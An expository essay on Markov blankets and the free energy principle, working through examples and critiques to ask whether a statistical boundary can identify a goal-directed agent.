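# Markov blankets and agency: whether a statistical boundary can mark out a goal-directed system

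## What a Markov blanket is and what counts as agency

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes a system's internal states statistically independent of its external states. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, as a tool for programs that reason under uncertainty. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, and others later used it in biology to define the boundary between an organism and its surroundings in statistical terms. They also conclude that a thing with such a boundary, if it lasts, will appear to model its world and act to keep itself going.

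A rock, a cell and a person all have boundaries. The person pursues goals, the rock does not, and people disagree about the cell. Whether the boundary alone can show which of them pursues goals depends on what the statistical boundary is and what counts as a goal.

### Conditional independence

Two variables are independent if learning one changes nothing about what to expect of the other. They are conditionally independent given a third if the same holds for someone who already knows the third. Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, write this as

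P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) · P(y | z)

for all values x, y and z where z has a probability above zero. The vertical bar reads "given". Their interest was in economy. A program that knows which facts are irrelevant to a question, given what it knows already, can ignore them and work with local information.

In a simple example, the temperature outside a house affects the temperature of its wall, which affects the temperature of the room behind it. Each of these two links has a correlation of 0.8, and nothing else connects the three temperatures. Pearl (2013), in *Linear Models*, describes a rule that the geneticist Sewall Wright devised in 1921 for calculating the correlation between two variables by multiplying the strengths of the links along each connecting path and then adding the results. Here there is only one path, so the outside and room temperatures have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64,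 and measuring the outside temperature gives a good deal of information about the room's.

Now suppose that this person also knows the temperature of the wall. The correlation that remains between outside (O) and inside (I) once the boundary (B) is fixed is the partial correlation:

ρ(O, I | B) = [ρ(O, I) − ρ(O, B) · ρ(I, B)] / √[(1 − ρ(O, B)²)(1 − ρ(I, B)²)]

The numerator is 0.64 − 0.64, so the partial correlation is zero. For normally distributed variables, a partial correlation of zero means conditional independence, so the wall screens the room from the garden. Screening is a much weaker condition than isolation, since the room still warms up when the day does. But once the wall's temperature is known, the garden's temperature provides no further information about the room's.

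Conditioning can also make independent variables dependent. Let X and Y be independent causes, each with a variance of 1, and let their common effect Z be X + Y plus random noise, also with a variance of 1. Z then has a variance of 3, and each cause correlates with it at 1/√3, or about 0.58. The correlation between X and Y is zero without conditioning on Z. With Z fixed, the same formula gives a partial correlation of (0 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = −0.5.

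If Z is 3, for example, the best guess is that X, Y and the noise each contributed 1. If X then turns out to be 2, only 1 remains for Y and the noise to share, so the best guess for Y falls to 0.5. A variable like Z, on which two arrows converge, is called a collider. *W as the Edge of a Wedge* (2024), a paper on quantum correlations, gives the everyday example of a college that admits students who excel either academically or at sport, two talents that are unrelated in the general population. Among the college's students, the two are strongly negatively correlated, because anyone there who is poor at one must be good at the other. Pearl complains in a footnote that even seasoned reviewers for reputable journals reject papers because they do not believe such a bias can arise.

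### Pearl's definition

Pearl's networks consist of variables joined by arrows, with no loops. An arrow runs from a "parent" to a "child", usually from a cause to its effect. In such a network, a variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents together form a Markov blanket for it. Once their values are known, no other variable in the network carries further information about it.

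The children's other parents are on the list because of colliders. Pearl and colleagues work with a graph of five variables that can be read as the season, rain, a lawn sprinkler, wet pavement and slippery pavement. The season points to rain and the sprinkler, both of those point to wet pavement, and wet pavement points to slippery pavement. The blanket of rain consists of the season, the wet pavement and the sprinkler. Slipperiness is left out because it adds no information about rain once the pavement is known to be wet. The sprinkler is included because, when the pavement is known to be wet, learning that the sprinkler was running makes rain less likely.

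A blanket in this sense need not be a surface or even lie in space. Suppose that each day's weather depends only on the previous day's. Then Monday and Wednesday form Tuesday's blanket, although Tuesday is not an agent. *Markov blankets in the brain* cautions that a blanket is a statistical boundary and not necessarily a physical one such as a membrane. In *Answering Schrödinger's question*, Ramstead, Badcock and Friston (2018) include as an example a chosen set of World Wide Web nodes that surrounds a province. The blanket is also not always unique, and Pearl and colleagues note that the one their procedure produces may be larger than necessary.

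Every variable in every such network has a blanket, so the 1988 definition does not by itself distinguish agents from other things. An account that uses blankets to identify agents needs a further criterion.

The correlations do not show the direction of influence. If we reverse both arrows in the house example, so that the room heats the wall and the wall heats the garden, the correlations are still 0.8, 0.8 and 0.64, and the correlation between room and garden is still zero once the wall is known. Screening alone therefore cannot distinguish a system that is influenced by its surroundings from one that influences them. Any account of an agent needs that distinction, because an agent has to do both.

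### Internal, external, sensory and active states

Friston proposed the free energy principle as a theory of the brain and later extended it to living systems in general. The principle is that a persisting system with a Markov blanket can be described as minimising variational free energy. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) points out that this statistical quantity is not a free energy in the physicist's sense. Active inference is a family of models that use the same kind of quantity to simulate perception and action. A researcher can find such a model useful for studying, say, a rat in a maze without accepting the free energy principle.

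The free energy principle adds direction to Pearl's blanket by splitting it into sensory states, which carry influences inward, and active states, which carry them outward. Together with the internal and external states, these make four groups, which Friston (2013) illustrates with a cell in *Life as we know it*. The table follows his example and a similar one in *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*.

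| Group | In a cell | No direct influence from |
|---|---|---|
| External states | the fluid around the cell | internal states |
| Sensory states | receptors on the cell membrane | internal states |
| Active states | actin filaments, the protein fibres beneath the membrane | external states |
| Internal states | the chemistry of the interior | external states |

Twelve directed influences are possible among four groups. The partition excludes the four in the right-hand column and permits the other eight. A diagram in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* also marks those four as the only missing ones. In the cell, the permitted influences form a circuit. A nutrient molecule binds to a receptor, which sets off reactions in the interior. The reactions lengthen or shorten the filaments, and the filaments push against the membrane and move the cell through the fluid, which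 changes what reaches the receptors next.

Two of the prohibitions are straightforward, since they stop inside and outside from affecting each other except through the blanket. The other two, that internal states do not directly influence sensory states and that external states do not directly influence active states, seem more arbitrary. The collider gives one reason for them. If internal and external states both acted directly on the same blanket variable, it would be their common effect, and conditioning on it would make them dependent rather than independent.

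This reasoning works for a system at a single moment. But the circuit through the cell is a loop, and Pearl's graphs don't allow loops, so his definition applies to a living system only with added assumptions about how the system changes over time. *Markov blankets in the brain* calls these assumptions mild, but critics disagree.

Friston argues in the 2013 paper that a candle flame has a visible edge but cannot have a Markov blanket, because the gas streaming from its surface destroys any pattern of molecular interactions almost at once. A blanket requires the pattern of what influences what to change slowly compared with the states themselves. A single organism can have many blankets. *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* draws one around the brain, with the sensory receptors and the muscles as the boundary, so most of the body falls outside. Ramstead and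 colleagues nest blankets, with cells inside organs and organs inside the body. If having a blanket is sufficient for agency, then a person's liver is an agent as well as the person.

### Four grades, from persistence to intentional action

Whether that would be absurd depends on what "agent" means. Broadly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, an agent is a being with the capacity to act, and the standard conception in philosophy explains action through intention. The encyclopedia's entry on action reports the philosopher Donald Davidson's view that an action is something an agent does that was intentional under some description. A woman who jerks her head to get rid of an insect may accidentally bid at an auction, but she has still acted, because she meant to shake off the insect. However, the *Agency* entry also allows that beings incapable of intentional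 action seem to show genuine agency, which leaves room for animals and perhaps for cells.

Finer distinctions than "agent" and "not an agent" are useful. The four grades below are a working division, and authors draw the lines between them differently.

The lowest is persistence, which means staying within a characteristic range of states over time, by whatever means. A rock on a hillside persists for thousands of years because little happens to it that could break it up. A cell has to work to persist. *Multiscale integration* describes it as assembling its own boundary, which it must keep maintaining or dissolve into its surroundings.

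A system regulates itself when it returns to a characteristic range after a disturbance through its own activity. A thermostat wired to a heater does this: if someone opens a window and the room drops from 20 degrees to 17, the heater comes on and the room returns to 20. A rock warmed by the afternoon sun also returns to its usual temperature at night, but this is not regulation, because heat flows out of the rock as it would out of any warm object.

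Goal-directedness requires more flexibility. A goal-directed system would change its behaviour if a different behaviour led to the same outcome. A rat that has learned to turn left for food in a maze will start turning right, after some fruitless trips, if the food is moved to the right. A thermostat fails this test. If an electrician crosses the wires so that the signal for heat starts the air conditioning, the thermostat will keep signalling for heat in a cold room, and the room will get colder. The rat and the thermostat differ in how they would behave if the world worked differently, so an observer who only watches them under normal conditions may see no difference.

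The highest level is intentional action, which is goal-directed behaviour selected using a representation of the outcome. A person planning a trip to Lisbon compares the train with the flight before taking either, and she can drop both plans when she hears that the meeting has moved to Porto, without first making a wasted trip. It is hard to distinguish her case from the rat's from the outside, since the rat may well have some representation of the food, and researchers who study animals do not all draw the line in the same place.

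The grades apply to particular behaviours, so one organism can show several at once. On the way to the station, the traveller is carrying out a plan and also sweating, which is regulation. A higher grade does not always include the lower ones. Intentional action is by definition a kind of goal-directed behaviour, but an animal can pursue a goal that kills it, and that behaviour is goal-directed without meeting the lowest grade.

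We can classify any proposed criterion of agency by the lowest grade on this scale that it includes. A criterion that includes the rock detects persistence, whatever its author calls it, and one that includes the thermostat but not the rock detects regulation. The standard conception includes only the traveller. Friston uses the vocabulary of agency much more freely. His table of definitions describes sensory states as "the agent's sensations" and internal states as the states of the agent for any system with the four-way partition, although in the text he mostly writes that such systems "appear" to infer and to act.

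Having a Markov blanket is not enough for even the lowest grade of agency, as the Tuesday example shows. Screening is a fact about probabilities, and it can hold even if nothing lasts or responds to a disturbance. Goal-directedness requires still more, because it concerns what a system would do under conditions that may never arise. The free energy principle is an attempt to get from a blanket to goal-directedness by adding one premise, that the system with the blanket persists.

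## How the free energy principle reads goals into a boundary

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, ask what a thing must do if it exists, whereas theories in biology often ask what a thing must do in order to exist. Their answer is the free energy principle, which they call almost tautological. They define a thing as something with a Markov blanket that lasts, and derive the rest from standard results in statistical physics. They conclude that such a thing will look as if it models its world and acts on it, which does not sound like a tautology. The goals enter partway through the derivation, so the order of the steps and the assumptions behind each one matter.

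### A noisy system that settles down

The derivation starts with an equation for how the state of the world changes over time:

dx/dt = f(x) + ω

Here x stands for all the variables, both inside and outside the thing. The flow f(x) is the rate at which they would change without noise, and ω is random fluctuation. Friston and colleagues assume that f stays the same over the period of interest, and that the fluctuations are so much faster than the states that each one is independent of the last and follows a normal distribution. The same equation can also describe a grain of pollen in water.

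The noise makes the exact state unpredictable, but the probability of each state changes in a lawful way. The second assumption is that these probabilities eventually stop changing, which puts the system in a steady state. Friston and colleagues justify this by defining a thing as certain independencies in a probability distribution. If the distribution keeps changing, the thing may exist for only an instant, so anyone who speaks of a thing that lasts is assuming a steady state, at least while it lasts. The argument therefore assumes persistence, but in a rather weak form, because the mathematics applies equally to a high-entropy steady state, in which the system wanders over a great many states, as a gas does once it has filled a room.

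Surprisal, the negative logarithm of a state's probability, is high for improbable states. In a steady state, the flow has two parts, leaving aside a correction term that vanishes in simple cases. One part runs down the slope of surprisal towards more probable states and balances the noise, which scatters the system back towards less probable ones. The other part circulates among states with equal surprisal.

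Let x be the number of degrees by which a rock on a hillside is warmer than usual. Suppose the rock cools by 0.5 degrees an hour for each degree of excess, and that gusts and passing clouds add noise with a variance of 1 per hour. Its temperature then settles into a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The surprisal is x²/2 plus a constant, and its slope is x. Multiplying the slope by half the noise variance gives 0.5x, which is the rate of cooling, so the rock descends its surprisal. But the surprisal was derived from the cooling rate and the noise, so saying that the rock descends it only restates that warm rocks cool.

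### Two regressions and a belief

The third assumption is that the steady state contains a Markov blanket. Critics doubt that many real systems meet this condition. In *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021) work out what follows for systems that do meet it and have a normal distribution overall. They point out that such a blanket does not rule out direct influence between inside and outside, and give a three-variable example in which inside and outside drive each other. Prohibiting the four influences is therefore an extra assumption.

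Each state of the blanket gives a best guess for the external state and another for the internal state. In the house example, the wall is the blanket between the garden and the room. Its temperature, b, is measured from its average, as are the garden and room temperatures from theirs. The wall's temperature still has a correlation of 0.8 with each of the other two. The garden temperature varies as much as the wall's, and the room temperature varies half as much. The expected garden temperature is therefore 0.8b and the expected room temperature is 0.4b, so the first is always twice the second. When the wall is 1.5 degrees above its average, the best guess is that the garden is 1.2 degrees above its average and the room is 0.6 degrees above its own.

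Da Costa and colleagues use the term "synchronisation map" for the rule that converts the expected internal state into the expected external state. In the house, the rule doubles the number. The next step is to read the internal state as encoding a belief about the outside, so that a room at 0.6 encodes the belief that the garden is at 1.2. Strictly, this belief is a normal distribution centred on 1.2. Da Costa and colleagues give it the same variance as the true distribution of external states given the blanket, which is 0.36 here, so only the centre depends on the internal state. "Belief" is a technical term for such a distribution and does not imply that the room has mental states.

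The map does not always exist. Suppose the blanket has two parts, a wall and a window, and that the room's temperature depends only on the wall while the garden's is related to both. Two blanket states could then have the same expected room temperature but different expected garden temperatures, so no rule could recover the garden's expected temperature from the room's. Da Costa and colleagues prove that the map exists exactly when this never happens. If the internal states have at least as many dimensions as the blanket, and the couplings between them are random, it exists with probability one. The fourth assumption is therefore that the inside has enough capacity to register any difference at the boundary that matters for what lies outside. Their example is the visual cortex, which needs enough patterns of activity to cover all the scenes an eye might face, but a room behind a single wall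 also meets the condition.

Apart from that condition, it is hard to see what the belief adds to two regressions on the same variable. Regression on the wall predicts 0.8b for the garden and 0.4b for the room. Both are proportional to b, so they are proportional to each other. Halving the garden's expected temperature gives the room's, so the garden also encodes a belief about the room. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) accept this consequence in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*. They write that external states can also be cast as inferring internal ones, and suggest that organisms shaping their niche are an example. The regressions alone give no reason to think that anything uses the encoded value, though in an animal a researcher could check whether it guides what the animal does next.

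### Free energy

The actual internal state fluctuates around its expected value, so the encoded belief can be wrong. Variational free energy adds a measure of this error to the surprisal:

F(b, μ) = D[q_μ(η) ‖ p(η | b)] − ln p(b, μ)

Here η is the external state, b the blanket state, μ the internal state, and q_μ the belief that μ encodes. The first term is the divergence of the belief from the true conditional distribution of external states. It is the average, weighted by the belief's probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of the belief's probability for each external state to the true conditional probability. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The second term is the surprisal of the blanket and internal states together. Since the divergence is never negative, free energy is an upper bound on surprisal.

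Statisticians use this bound because surprisal is often impossible to compute, since it requires summing the probability of an observation over every hidden cause that might have produced it. *A tale of two densities* (Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston, 2019) explains that free energy turns this into an optimisation problem, in which a program adjusts a belief until free energy is as low as possible. The statistician has to supply a generative model, which is a joint distribution over causes and observations. In the derivation, Da Costa and colleagues treat the steady-state density itself as the model instead of supplying one, with external states as the causes and blanket and internal states as their consequences.

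The table gives the values for the house when the wall is 1.5 degrees above average. It leaves out a constant that is the same in every row.

| Room temperature | Centre of the encoded belief about the garden | Divergence | Surprisal | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.000 | 3.125 | 5.125 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.500 | 1.625 | 2.125 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.000 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.500 | 1.625 | 2.125 |

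Free energy is lowest at 0.6, which is also the room's most likely temperature given the wall. The two must coincide because, for a fixed blanket state, the most likely internal state has the lowest surprisal by definition, and Da Costa and colleagues constructed the belief so that the divergence is zero at that state. The divergence is never negative, so adding it to the surprisal leaves the minimum in the same place. Expected internal states therefore minimise free energy in any system that meets the assumptions, whatever it is made of.

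The last step concerns change over time. Suppose a stove warms the room to 0.9 and then goes out, while the wall stays at 1.5. The room cools back towards 0.6. In the language of free energy, it has corrected its estimate of the garden's temperature from 1.8 to 1.2. Da Costa and colleagues simulate abstract systems like this from improbable blanket states. They find that free energy, averaged over many runs, falls almost steadily as the systems relax, simply because probable regions have low free energy. The circulating part of the flow can still push free energy up for a while. In a system with no noise and only circulation, free energy rises and falls for ever, but they set such systems aside as unlike living ones.

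### From probable states to preferred states

So far the derivation covers only something like perception. To include action, Da Costa and colleagues split the blanket into sensory and active states. Each sensory state has an expected active state, which also minimises free energy. The mapping from one to the other amounts to a third regression. Suppose a heater tends to run half a kilowatt above its average for each degree that a thermometer reads below its own average. The regression coefficient, −0.5 kilowatts per degree, looks like the gain of a control system, and the average reading looks like its set-point.

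Da Costa and colleagues extend this comparison to PID controllers, which respond to the current error, accumulated past errors and the error's rate of change. These and a simpler variant make up more than 90 per cent of the controllers in engineered systems. In one of their simulations, the active and sensory states move in opposite directions, with a slight delay, until both settle at their averages.

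The comparison with control fits the heater. But the gains are calculated from the steady-state covariances, and the same calculation would produce gains for a lake that evaporates faster on warm days and cools as a result. Because the covariances are of the same kind in both cases, determining whether the lake regulates itself requires looking at the mechanism.

Goals enter the account here as a new name for the steady state. Da Costa and colleagues write that active and internal states respond to disturbances so as to maintain the steady state, "which we interpret as the agent's preferences or goal". The 2020 paper makes the same identification in a parenthesis, after describing the steady state as what a system returns to when perturbed. This step leaves the system's dynamics unchanged, but redescribes the states it often occupies as states it prefers, and its tendency to return to them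 as a tendency to seek them.

Calling a system's probable states its preferred states often does no harm. A body temperature near 37 degrees, for example, is both likely for a person and good for her. But someone with chronic insomnia is usually awake at three in the morning while trying to sleep, so her most probable state at that hour is not the one she prefers.

A defender could point out that researchers who build active-inference models write an agent's preferences as probabilities. Da Costa and colleagues explain that a simulated agent may have an optimistic model, which scores the sensations it prefers as more likely. A simulated insomniac would then expect to be asleep and act to bring that about. This is a good way to model the pursuit of a goal, but the derivation does the reverse by interpreting a probability as a preference. In the model, the insomniac's expectation can differ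 from how often she actually sleeps. The steady-state density gives only how often the system occupies each state, so it cannot represent that difference.

### Friston's simulated particles

Friston argued in *Life as we know it* that almost any system with a Markov blanket will appear to preserve its own integrity. He supported this with a simulation and a proof he called heuristic. Earlier versions of the theory held that systems which do not minimise free energy cannot exist, because their states would disperse. Friston thought this somewhat tautological and reversed it, arguing that any system that exists will appear to minimise free energy. The proof assumes that the system is ergodic, which means that over a long enough period, the share of time it spends in a state equals the probability of finding it there.

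In the proof, internal and active states do not respond directly to external states, yet they move along slopes that depend on external states. Friston resolves this apparent paradox by averaging. For any combination of blanket and internal states, their flow equals its average over the external states that usually accompany that combination. Internal states therefore behave as if they had information about what lies beyond the blanket.

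Friston then introduces entropy, a measure of how widely a system's states spread out. In an ergodic system, the long-run average of surprisal equals entropy, so limiting average surprisal also limits entropy. A system that keeps its surprisal low stays within a limited range of states, which Friston describes as preserving its integrity. But assuming a settled distribution already fixes how widely the states spread, so the conclusion adds little to the premise.

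The simulation contains 128 particles, each with a position and three "electrochemical" variables that fluctuate chaotically. The particles affect one another only at short range. They repel each other strongly when very close, attract each other more weakly when their electrochemical states match, and are constantly pulled towards the centre. A randomly chosen third of them cannot influence the electrochemical states of others. With some settings the particles behaved like a gas or a crystal, or never settled, but with most they formed a jostling cluster after about 1,000 seconds of simulated time. Friston ran the system for 2,048 seconds, picked out the eight most interconnected particles as the internal states, and identified the blanket around them.

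He first tested whether electrochemical activity in the internal particles could predict the movements of the 82 external ones. As a control, he repeated the analysis with the external record reversed in time. For five external particles, the prediction using the original record was stronger than the best result in the control, which would happen by chance about once in 2,000 times. The particle with the most predictable movements was the one furthest from the internal group. In a second test, he stopped the internal, sensory or active particles from influencing the electrochemistry of their neighbours. Each of these three "lesions" made the cluster fall apart, whereas it held its arrangement for another 512 seconds when left undisturbed.

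The first test shows a statistical dependence between inside and outside, as one would expect if the two interact through a blanket. Friston himself asks whether the internal states predict external events or cause them. The second test shows that the cluster depends on its internal interactions. However, Friston had made the attraction between particles depend on matching electrochemical states, so a lesion that cuts the electrochemical coupling also weakens what holds them together. Cutting the bonds in a crystal would destroy its shape too. If the cluster found another way to hold together when its usual way was blocked, that would be evidence for something closer to a goal. Friston also concedes that a petrified stone has low entropy without acting on its environment, and he suggests that living things differ because they move among a limited set of states.

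### What "as if" commits its authors to

Friston writes that systems "will appear to" model their world and act on it, and Da Costa and colleagues write that they "look as if" they do. Read literally, these phrases mean that the equations of inference fit the system's average behaviour. They leave open whether anything inside the system computes a belief. Similarly, a physicist can use the principle of least action to calculate where a thrown ball will land without supposing that the ball compares paths. Friston and colleagues themselves compare the free energy principle to the principle of least action, and say that it is a general description of things and, as mathematics, cannot be falsified. However, a researcher who proposes a specific generative model for a specific organism does make a falsifiable claim.

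The wording also lets supporters disagree about what happens inside the system. Ramstead and colleagues reject the view that generative models are map-like structures in the brain, and treat them as part of how an organism controls its actions. An advocate can therefore accept the principle without positing inner representations of the world, the feature that separates intentional action from other goal-directed behaviour.

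Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, give a different reason for the caution. They argue that the blanket hides internal states by construction, so an observer can only say that the inside looks as if it is inferring the outside. This is hard to reconcile with how the same group tests its ideas. Friston read the internal states of his particles directly, and Da Costa and colleagues propose recording an organism's neural activity alongside its receptors and surroundings to find out whether a synchronisation map exists.

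If "appears to" is meant literally, the principle does not imply that rocks have beliefs, but it also gives no grounds for saying that cells have goals. Some supporters leave the qualification out. *Five Fristonian Formulae* (Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues, 2025) describes minimising free energy as the fundamental imperative of goal-directed behaviour at every scale, from organelles to societies. That is a claim about what drives these systems, but the derivation supports only a weaker claim about how an observer can describe them.

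### Trajectories in place of a steady state

A steady state is an awkward assumption for organisms, which grow, age and die. *Path integrals* no longer assumes that a steady state exists or has any particular form, and assigns probabilities to whole trajectories instead of to states. The improbability of a trajectory depends on how far noise has pushed the system away from its flow, so the most likely trajectory is the one with no push at all. The paper also allows fluctuations that are smooth in time, whereas the earlier treatment required each fluctuation to be independent of the last.

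The flow must also keep the same form over the interval, which may be short. The fluctuations must be normally distributed and independent across the four groups of states, and the prohibited influences must be absent. Under these conditions, the blanket follows from the pattern of influence. No variable's flow depends on both internal and external states, so no collider links them, and the internal and external trajectories are independent given the full history of the sensory and active states.

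To get from there to beliefs, Friston and colleagues assume that different blanket trajectories lead to different most likely internal trajectories. Each most likely internal trajectory then identifies one blanket trajectory, which in turn determines a distribution over external trajectories. As before, free energy and surprisal share a minimum because of how they define the belief, and they remark that the proof is straightforward by construction. Extending the result to action also requires that sensory trajectories alone screen off the active and internal trajectories from the external ones.

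Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024), in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, separate having a blanket from encoding beliefs, which earlier treatments had joined by definition. They call anything with a blanket over some period a particle, including planets as well as cells and people. A particle is "cognitive" only if its internal trajectories also encode beliefs about external ones. Under this definition, a boundary alone is not enough for a system to have beliefs, even in the technical sense.

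The change also affects what "preferred" means. In the steady-state version, a system's preferred states were at least ones it kept returning to. In the newer version, the system need not return to anything, and Friston and colleagues say that its most likely trajectories can be interpreted as the preferred trajectories that characterise it. A boulder rolling downhill also has a most likely trajectory, and calling it the boulder's preference would not explain why the boulder rolls. The newer version covers more systems but lacks the one feature that made the older one resemble the pursuit of a goal.

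### The missing premise

In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) takes agents to be entities that act, perceive and pursue goals. He proposes formal definitions of entities, action and perception, but explicitly leaves goal pursuit undefined. The free energy derivation also leaves it undefined, but the word "preferred" makes the omission harder to notice.

The thermostat with crossed wires goes on cooling the room until the heat leaking in through the walls balances the air conditioning. Suppose the room settles at 8 degrees. This is a new steady state, and if probable states are preferred states, the system now prefers 8 degrees and is succeeding. The rat in the maze also settles into a new pattern once it has learned to turn right. The derivation describes both in the same way, although only the rat has changed its behaviour to reach the same outcome as before.

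To tell them apart, we need a premise that fixes the goal independently of where the system ends up, so that the system can settle somewhere and still have failed. The claim that the rat is looking for food is such a premise, because it can be true on days when the rat finds none.

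## Whether real systems have the required boundary

The derivation needs a steady state in which the blanket screens the inside of a system from the outside. In *Life as we know it*, Friston argued that short-range forces are enough to produce such a blanket, because distant parts of a system then affect each other only through what lies between them. This conflates a claim about influence with a claim about probability. The first is that the inside and outside affect each other only through the sensory and active states. The second is that someone who knows the present state of the boundary learns nothing more about the outside by examining the inside. A cell could satisfy the first claim but not the second, in which case the derivation would not apply to it.

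### Why a boundary can carry every influence and still not screen

Suppose the sun heats the wall of the house, and the wall warms both the room behind it and the garden in front of it. An hour ago the wall was hot, but a shower has since cooled it to its average temperature, while the room and the garden still hold some of the heat. Someone who knows only the wall's present temperature would expect the room and the garden to be at their average temperatures too. If she then finds that the room is warm, she should suspect that the wall was hot recently, and so that the garden is warm as well. She can therefore learn something about the garden from the room that she can't learn from the wall's present temperature, although the room and the garden affect each other only through the wall.

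Her difficulty is that the wall's present temperature does not show what its past temperatures were, yet both sides still carry traces of them. Feedback makes this worse, because an influence that goes round a loop keeps leaving new traces on both sides. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) attributes the early intuitions about blankets in the free energy principle to graphs like Pearl's, which have no loops.

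### A counterexample with four variables

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, proved that neither claim implies the other. Their first counterexample has one external variable (η), one sensory (s), one active (a) and one internal (μ):

dη/dt = −η − (2/3)s − (2/3)a + noise

ds/dt = −s − (2/3)η − (2/3)a + noise

da/dt = −a − (2/3)s − (2/3)μ + noise

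dμ/dt = −μ − (2/3)s − (2/3)a + noise

All eight permitted influences have the same strength, and the four prohibited ones are zero. The noise is independent and equally strong for each variable. The system settles into a normal distribution in which η and μ have a correlation of 0.44. Once s and a are both known, the correlation falls to 36/236, or about 0.15. It would fall to zero if s and a formed a Markov blanket. Some correlation remains because s and a each act on both sides, as with the sunlit wall.

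Biehl and colleagues show that if one of the two strengths in this family of systems is fixed, the remaining dependence between inside and outside vanishes at only a few isolated values of the other. In their second counterexample, as in the three-variable example from Da Costa and colleagues, inside and outside are exactly independent given the blanket, even though they act on each other directly.

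A further objection applies even when screening holds. Newer versions of the theory attach the encoded belief to the most likely internal state given the blanket, rather than to the actual internal state. In the house example, the most likely internal state was 0.4 times the wall's temperature, which can be calculated from the wall alone. The boundary therefore carries at least as much information about the belief as the inside does, and Biehl and colleagues find it unclear why the encoding should be attributed to the inside. They leave open whether the theory can be repaired. They also exempt models that assume an agent that minimises free energy, since those models do not try to derive the agent from a boundary.

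### How often linear systems have a blanket

One counterexample does not show that blankets are rare. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined a whole class of systems: linear ones with noise and weak coupling, which are about the simplest that can have feedback and stay out of equilibrium. They expanded the dependence that remains after conditioning on the boundary in powers of the coupling strength. The first-order term is zero, so a blanket is a good approximation when coupling is very weak. With one variable of each kind, the second-order term is

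H(η, μ) ≈ −[C(η, s) · C(μ, s) + C(η, a) · C(μ, a)] / 4σ²

Here C(η, s) measures how strongly the sensory variable influences the external one, the other C terms are defined in the same way, and σ² measures the noise. H(η, μ) is zero exactly when inside and outside are independent given the blanket. Each product multiplies a boundary variable's effect on the inside by its effect on the outside, so the formula expresses the sunlit wall example mathematically.

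The term vanishes if no boundary variable acts on both sides. This happens in a one-way loop, where influence runs only from the outside to the sensory state, then to the inside, the active state and back to the outside. It also happens when the boundary has two layers, an inner one that touches the inside and an outer one that touches the outside. These exceptions generally hold only while coupling is weak, because longer routes around the system create dependence as coupling strengthens. Perfectly symmetric couplings preserve the blanket at any strength. But if every coupling is symmetric and the noise is uniform, the system is at equilibrium, unlike an organism, which takes in food and gives off waste.

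The derivation also restricts the circulating part of the flow, which moves a system among states of equal surprisal. In its strictest form, this restriction allows no circulation between the four groups of states. Aguilera and colleagues find that the groups must then influence each other symmetrically, so that only processes within a group can keep the system out of equilibrium. They consider this highly unusual for a living thing, which interacts asymmetrically with its environment.

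For a system that does have a blanket, they find that the free energy description fits the average flow over all the occasions on which the boundary is in a given state. The system's actual path depends on its history, which this average leaves out. In a simulation of six variables with couplings of ±0.1, a quantity driven by the average flow drifted like a random walk, while the quantity it was supposed to track did not. They compare this to the claim that a population maximises its fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what any one animal will do next. They also find that a map from expected internal states to expected external states often exists when there is no Markov blanket, so finding such a map in an animal's brain would not be evidence of a boundary.

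### Replies from defenders of the principle

Friston, Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied to Biehl in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*. They accept that some of the observations are correct but deny that any of them undermines the theory. Their main response is to narrow the principle. They now apply it only to blankets that emerge from sparse influences, a restriction they concede early formulations did not make explicit, and they rule out circulation between the internal and active states on one side and the external and sensory states on the other. The narrower principle excludes the worked counterexample, in which external and active states circulate together.

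Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, explain why circulation matters. For a linear system, they use the relation

J = (Q − Γ)H

J is the table of direct influences, Γ is the strength of the noise, and Q is the circulation. H is a table with a zero wherever two variables are independent given all the others. Without circulation, J is H multiplied by −Γ, so J and H have zeros in the same places, and variables that don't directly influence each other are independent given the others. With circulation, a direct influence can also be zero because two other quantities cancel. In Biehl's example, inside and outside are dependent, but the circulating terms exactly offset that dependence in J.

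Heins and Da Costa therefore agree with the critics that sparse influences do not guarantee a blanket. They show that, under the restriction on circulation, a blanket exists exactly when the circulation between external and sensory states, multiplied by the dependence between sensory and internal states, is zero. They expect this product to be zero in large systems where each part interacts with only a few neighbours, because the tables of circulation and dependence then consist mostly of zeros and their non-zero entries seldom line up. They say that whether real systems are like this depends on what one assumes about them beforehand.

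*On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) makes the much stronger conjecture that all sufficiently large, sparsely coupled random systems have a Markov blanket. It also reports a proof that, for many such systems, the probability of finding a blanket approaches certainty as the system grows. On this view, Aguilera and colleagues have shown only that blankets are rare in small systems. Dalton Sakthivadivel, a mathematician who works on the free energy principle, has also proposed "weak" blankets for large systems, which screen off the inside from the outside approximately rather than exactly. This is a reasonable amendment, since measurements rarely show exact independence, but it needs a threshold for how much leftover dependence is acceptable, and researchers then have to measure whether a system has a blanket.

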